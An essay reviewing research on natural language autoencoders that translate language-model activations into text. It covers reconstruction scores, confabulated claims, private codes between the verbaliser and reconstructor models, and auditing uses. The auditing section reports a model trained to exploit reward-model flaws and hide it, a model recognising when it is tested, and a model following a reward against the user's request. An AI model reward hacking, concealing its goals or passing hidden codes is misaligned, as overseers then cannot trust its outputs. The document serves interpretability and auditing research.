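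The explanations must therefore carry information that differs between inputs, but that information could be quite coarse. An explanation that names only the topic can give a better reconstruction than the mean activation. To score higher than shuffled pairs, an explanation has to fit its own activation better than it fits another input's. Neither result requires the explanation's individual claims to be true, because the reconstructor only needs to have learned which texts go with which activations.

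### The authors' own checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first looked for a hidden code between the two models. They paraphrased explanations, translated them into French and shuffled the order of their passages, then rebuilt the activations from the altered text. FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow during training.

Claude Haiku 4.5 also checked claims about the input against the input. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, it judged 64 per cent of claims about themes correct, compared with 28 per cent of claims about named entities and 24 per cent of claims about details. Given a passage on Korean history, for example, the NLA named a historical source that the passage never mentions. During training, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat and the quality of the writing declined.

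Deleting a true claim from an explanation hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting one related to the text hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. Both differences were noisy, so the team regards the reconstructor as only a weak check on single claims. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens were more often true, and the team advises reading for recurring themes. But recurrence is not independent confirmation, because neighbouring activations come from nearly the same context and one verbaliser could easily make the same mistake about all of them.

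Finally, the team tested whether a grader could use the explanations to predict known facts about the input or the model's behaviour. On five such tasks, scores rose along with FVE for all three Claude models, but some gains were small. Classification accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent, so nearly all of that accuracy came from the warm start. The team points out that a model given the full input would probably do well on every task. The tasks are therefore useful for comparing NLAs, but they can't show that an NLA reveals anything a reader of the text would miss.

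### Shuffled pairs and retrieval

The reproduction on Qwen2.5-7B included two baselines, a shuffled-pair control and explanations of random noise. Its author trained an NLA on layer 20, then applied it without retraining to all 28 layers, using 2,000 texts from web pages, Wikipedia, medical papers, code and Reddit.

From layer 10 to layer 25, matched pairs clearly beat both baselines. FVE was positive, and the correct activation was among the ten closest to the reconstruction, out of 500 candidates, more than 40 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent by chance. If the five sources were equally common, an explanation that revealed only the source would narrow the candidates to about 100 and succeed about 10 per cent of the time. The explanations therefore conveyed more than the source, although they can still beat an ordinary shuffle by identifying a narrower topic.

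At layers 0, 1 and 27, the matched pairs scored higher than random noise but no higher than the shuffled pairs. Comparing the NLA only with noise would have suggested that it worked at these layers too. Its explanations there reflected what activations at those layers have in common and nothing measurable about the particular text.

Chalnev independently developed a closely related method in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, published in March 2026. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev's explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the round trip from activation to text and back works, and doubted that the explanations were good. The explanations often got the broad topic and nearby wording right, but linear probes always classified the activations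 more accurately.

### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto examined individual claims in July 2026, using Anthropic's released NLA for layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B. Mismatched pairs had an average centred cosine of −0.001. This floor is so close to zero that the floor-normalised score, 0.84, is practically the same as the centred cosine. It corresponds to an FVE of 0.68 if the centred reconstructions are as long as the activations, or 0.71 if they have the length that maximises FVE. Both values are close to the accuracy Anthropic reports.

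A language model then replaced only one specific claim in an explanation with a false alternative. Dingeto called the claim grounded if the change lowered the score by more than a set threshold. The table gives the results for 1,517 claims.

| Threshold | Grounded claims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2–5.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5–2.9% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0–2.2% |

A less reliable editor would have hidden this result. One model that Dingeto tried as an editor made valid edits only 68.4 per cent of the time, compared with 99.3 per cent for the editor used for the table. The weaker model often rewrote the surrounding text as well, which raised the apparent share of grounded claims about sevenfold.

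About 98 per cent of the claims in the table are not grounded, but they may still be true. The figures for grounded claims are also a lower bound. In a control with a topic known to be in the activation, the reconstruction score identified the topic only 28 per cent of the time. If the flip test missed grounded claims equally often, correcting for this would raise the 2.1 per cent to about 7.5 per cent, but this is only a rough guide because the two procedures differ so much. Repetition lowers the figures further, because an explanation that mentions a rabbit in every passage still points to a rabbit after one mention has changed. And if 20 claims contributed equally to the score of 0.84, each would contribute 0.042, too little to pass the middle threshold.

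The problem lies partly in the activation rather than the NLA. Linear probes on a single activation recovered the gist of the input with a chance-corrected accuracy of about 18 per cent, but specific facts with only about 6 per cent. The verbaliser may often have generated specific facts that the activation did not contain. Reading a later layer would help a little. Dingeto examined 316 false claims whose true value was a single token. The model's own output step ranked that token among its top 50 for 0.6 per cent of the claims at the layer the NLA reads and for 10.1 per cent at layer 27.

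As a shuffled control for these probes, Dingeto first paired each prediction with the next activation in the list. This gave a chance level of 0.163, which was too high because neighbouring entries often came from the same document and held the same facts. Pairing each prediction with an activation half the dataset away brought the level down to true chance.

Dingeto also altered whole explanations to see which words the reconstructor needs.

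| Change to the explanation | Normalised score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Function words masked | 0.72 |
| Synonyms substituted | 0.70 |
| Word order shuffled | 0.32 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |

Dingeto concludes that the score depends mainly on the gist of the explanation. Another experiment suggests that specific words matter more than the flip test implies. Replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in an explanation at once with others of the same kind lowered the FVE of Anthropic's released NLAs by 0.394. Replacing the topics and styles but keeping the names lowered it by only 0.103. Both results can hold if each detail has little effect alone but the details matter together. A wrong name can still indicate the right kind of text, since an invented Korean king's name suggests Korean history almost as well as a real one. The reconstructor could therefore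 depend heavily on details that are mostly false.

### Private codes

Dingeto trained small models on stories generated from a template, so that the claims in each explanation could be checked against known facts. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. In the explanation, she was at a market with a mirror, yet the explanation scored 0.94, and changing either false word lowered the score. The verbaliser and the reconstructor were using these words as a code. Such codes appeared in all five runs with the standard training method.

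A second reconstructor, trained without seeing that verbaliser's output, exposed the private codes. The share of coded claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent, while the reconstruction still depended on true claims. Paraphrasing might not reveal a code of this kind, because a paraphrase or French translation of "market" still means a market. The paraphrase results for the Claude NLAs are therefore good evidence against codes in the exact wording but weaker evidence against codes in the meaning. Dingeto did not demonstrate private codes in the released Qwen NLA.

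### Similar scores from different kinds of text

If the reconstructor can learn almost any consistent relation between text and activations, very different explanations should reach similar scores. One group tested this by retraining NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code, changing only the warm-start text. For one version, Claude wrote deliberately false statements related to the input.

| Warm-start text | FVE after reinforcement learning | Claims judged true |
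|---|---|---|
| Claude's ordinary guesses | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.68 | 0.7% |
| Only the last paragraph of each guess | 0.67 | Not reported |
| Quotation of the last 64 tokens | 0.67 | Not reported |

The first two NLAs differ by only 0.02 in FVE, but the ordinary one's claims are true about ten times as often. Reinforcement learning raised the share of true claims only from 0.08 to 0.7 per cent in the NLA that started with falsehoods, and lowered it from 21 to 7.6 per cent in the ordinary one. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims on 1,000 texts from outside the training set.

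The false statements still carried information, since they usually quoted the final word correctly and stayed near the right theme. The last paragraph of a guess describes the end of the text, and an NLA that learned from that paragraph alone came within 0.03 of the ordinary one's FVE. An explanation that gets the final words right therefore seems able to achieve much of the FVE.

Reinforcement learning removed text that was the same for every input. The group added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every warm-start guess, and the sentence disappeared from the explanations within 100 training steps. A fixed sentence uses up limited space and gives the reconstructor no information about the input.

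The quotation result comes from a quick follow-up experiment. The verbaliser was poor at quoting, and before reinforcement learning the round trip had an FVE of only 0.19, compared with 0.35 for an ordinary NLA. After reinforcement learning, their scores were indistinguishable, and the quoting verbaliser wrote invented passages, often on roughly the right subject. Its reconstructor had reached 0.81 before reinforcement learning when given the real last 64 tokens, so a tool that copied out those tokens would have beaten every NLA in the table without explaining anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list copying the input as a way their objective could fail, and they found that their NLAs do it in part.

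Truthfulness can also change while FVE barely changes. Another experimenter, working with Qwen3.6-27B, added a reward for names and numbers that appear in the source text. Over 800 steps, the share of such details that matched the text rose from 12 to 42 per cent, while FVE rose only from 0.413 to 0.419. The reward checks for exact matches, so statements containing matched details may still be false.

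These experiments used two models from one family and fairly small training runs. They show that FVE can be high even when almost all the claims are false, but the share of false claims in a larger NLA has to be measured separately.

### Confabulation and Flow-NLA

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the usefulness and truth of explanations separately. They tested usefulness by having a language model answer questions about the source text after seeing only the explanation. They tested truth by having the same model compare each claim in the explanation with the text.

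Their strictest test of usefulness resembles shuffling explanations within a topic. They took 658 pairs of closely related texts and, for each pair, wrote a question whose answer differs between the two. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" differ on who lent the book. An explanation that mentions only the lending of a book fits both equally well. They then compared the judge's probability of answering correctly when given the right explanation with its probability when given the other text's, and took the logarithm of the ratio. This rose from 0.6–1.1 at the end of the warm start to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred updates, so the explanations carry information beyond the topic.

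Most of that rise came from the wrong explanation misleading the judge more strongly. The benefit of the right explanation over no explanation grew from 0.19–0.29 to 0.31–0.49. For a judge who starts at chance between two answers, the typical probability of the correct answer therefore rose from roughly 60–67 per cent to 68–82 per cent.

False claims increased over the same period. Across the checkpoints of each run, FVE correlated with an index of unsupported claims and writing defects at 0.78 to 0.96. Anything that grows steadily during training would correlate with FVE too, so the correlation alone does not show that better reconstruction causes confabulation.

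Lek and colleagues identify one thing the standard reward cannot see. Many activations may fit the same explanation, and the reconstructor has to give a single answer for all of them. Its best answer points along their average, just as the mean is the best constant answer for a whole corpus. If activations have length one and those that fit an explanation average to μ, the lowest possible expected error is

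2 − 2|μ|

Extra information that leaves μ unchanged does not reduce the expected error. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). An explanation that places it on the horizontal axis rules out two of the four, but the remaining two still average to zero, so the expected error stays at 2.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the explanation together with a noisy copy of the activation, and rewards the verbaliser when the explanation helps remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), an explanation that the activation is horizontal identifies it as (1, 0). Averaging over many noise levels matters because an almost clean copy makes the explanation unnecessary, while pure noise leaves the reconstructor with only the explanation, which brings back the original problem.

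| Model | NLA | Classification accuracy | Unsupported or contradicted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Released | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Retrained | 79.7% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Released | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Retrained | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Retrained | 77.5% | 81.3% |
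| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% |

Only 7.4 per cent of the released Qwen NLA's claims were supported, close to the 7.6 per cent that the retraining experiment found with a different judge and a different NLA. Flow-NLA made fewer false claims with about the same classification accuracy, but most of its claims were still false. Its reward doesn't compare claims with the text either, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it can still favour unsupported wording. Their theory explains why the new reward can credit more information, but not why the sentences conveying that information should be more accurate.

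### Identifying an activation without explaining it

These audits all test claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. NLA users are often more interested in claims about the model's reasoning. Šekrst and Geld argued in October 2026 that reconstruction cannot test those claims, however high the score.

They divide an explanation into a part that identifies the activation and a part that describes what it does. In their example, an explanation states that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to identify the activation. If so, the score would stay the same after someone deleted the claim about softening bad news or replaced it with a false one about guessing the reader's social class.

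They interpret the claim-deletion experiment in the same way. False claims related to the text helped the reconstruction more than unrelated ones did. This would be expected if claims help more the closer they are to the right region of activation space, with true claims helping most because they are usually closest. None of the deleted claims were about the model's reasoning.

Statements about reasoning may still affect the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, rebuilt the activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model, which had been giving even numbers against the user's request, then gave odd ones much more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the word affected the reconstruction and that the resulting vector affected behaviour. But they reply that the vector could work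 like an added instruction, so the result leaves open whether the original activation contained a belief about rewards, a representation of the prompt or a tendency towards certain answers.

They propose testing a sample of these characterising statements by intervention, reporting characterising and identifying statements separately, and publishing the error rate for claims that can be checked. An easy version of the test would be to edit one statement and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it does, the researcher can use the difference between the two reconstructions to steer the model. Dingeto's results suggest that most single edits would barely change the reconstruction, which would leave most statements unverified.

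### The case from auditing

Defenders of NLAs can answer that auditors need leads, and an explanation full of false details can still provide a good one. During the audit of Opus 4.6, an early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian well before the reply began, and in one transcript even before the user mentioned vodka. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. The discovery doesn't depend on whether any single explanation was accurate.

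Their tests for evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognises that it is being tested, use ordinary coding sessions as a baseline. They took explanations at 50 random tokens of each transcript and counted the transcript if any explanation referred to a test. In the coding sessions, 2 of 50 transcripts counted, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations where the team tried it. The explanations therefore track some difference between tests and normal use across many inputs. Šekrst and Geld object that this difference could be the artificial style of the prompts rather than a belief about being tested.

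The most demanding trial used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its developers had trained to exploit known flaws in a reward model and to hide this. A reward model is the system that scores answers during training. AI agents had to find the root cause of the behavior. Agents with an NLA succeeded without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. SAEs did not help. The NLA did not help agents find significantly more of the individual flaws. It mainly helped them connect a flaw they had already noticed with the idea of reward-model bias.

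The verbaliser in this trial started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained information about the hidden objective, and it could have mentioned that objective regardless of the activation it received. However, NLAs at a later layer often mentioned specific biases but not reward models, so the reports depended at least partly on the activations. A more direct control would be to pass activations from a Haiku model without the hidden objective to the same verbaliser.

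Bazzani and Mossing tested whether explanations can reveal something that the model fails to report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language, using 32 phrasings of the question. With almost every phrasing, the model was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of a few activations than when it read the text. This partly answers the objection that the text alone would do as well, at least for small models. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone.

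Their results also show that better reconstruction does not always make explanations more useful for auditing. In 12 training runs, every auditing and diagnostic score improved during the first 100 steps. The scores for identifying a book's period and for revealing how the model solved a mathematics problem then declined, even as reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true claims for a final 50 steps made the explanations substantially more accurate, and only the detection of concepts that the researchers had injected got meaningfully worse. Using the same reward throughout training made the explanations vague and full of hedges.
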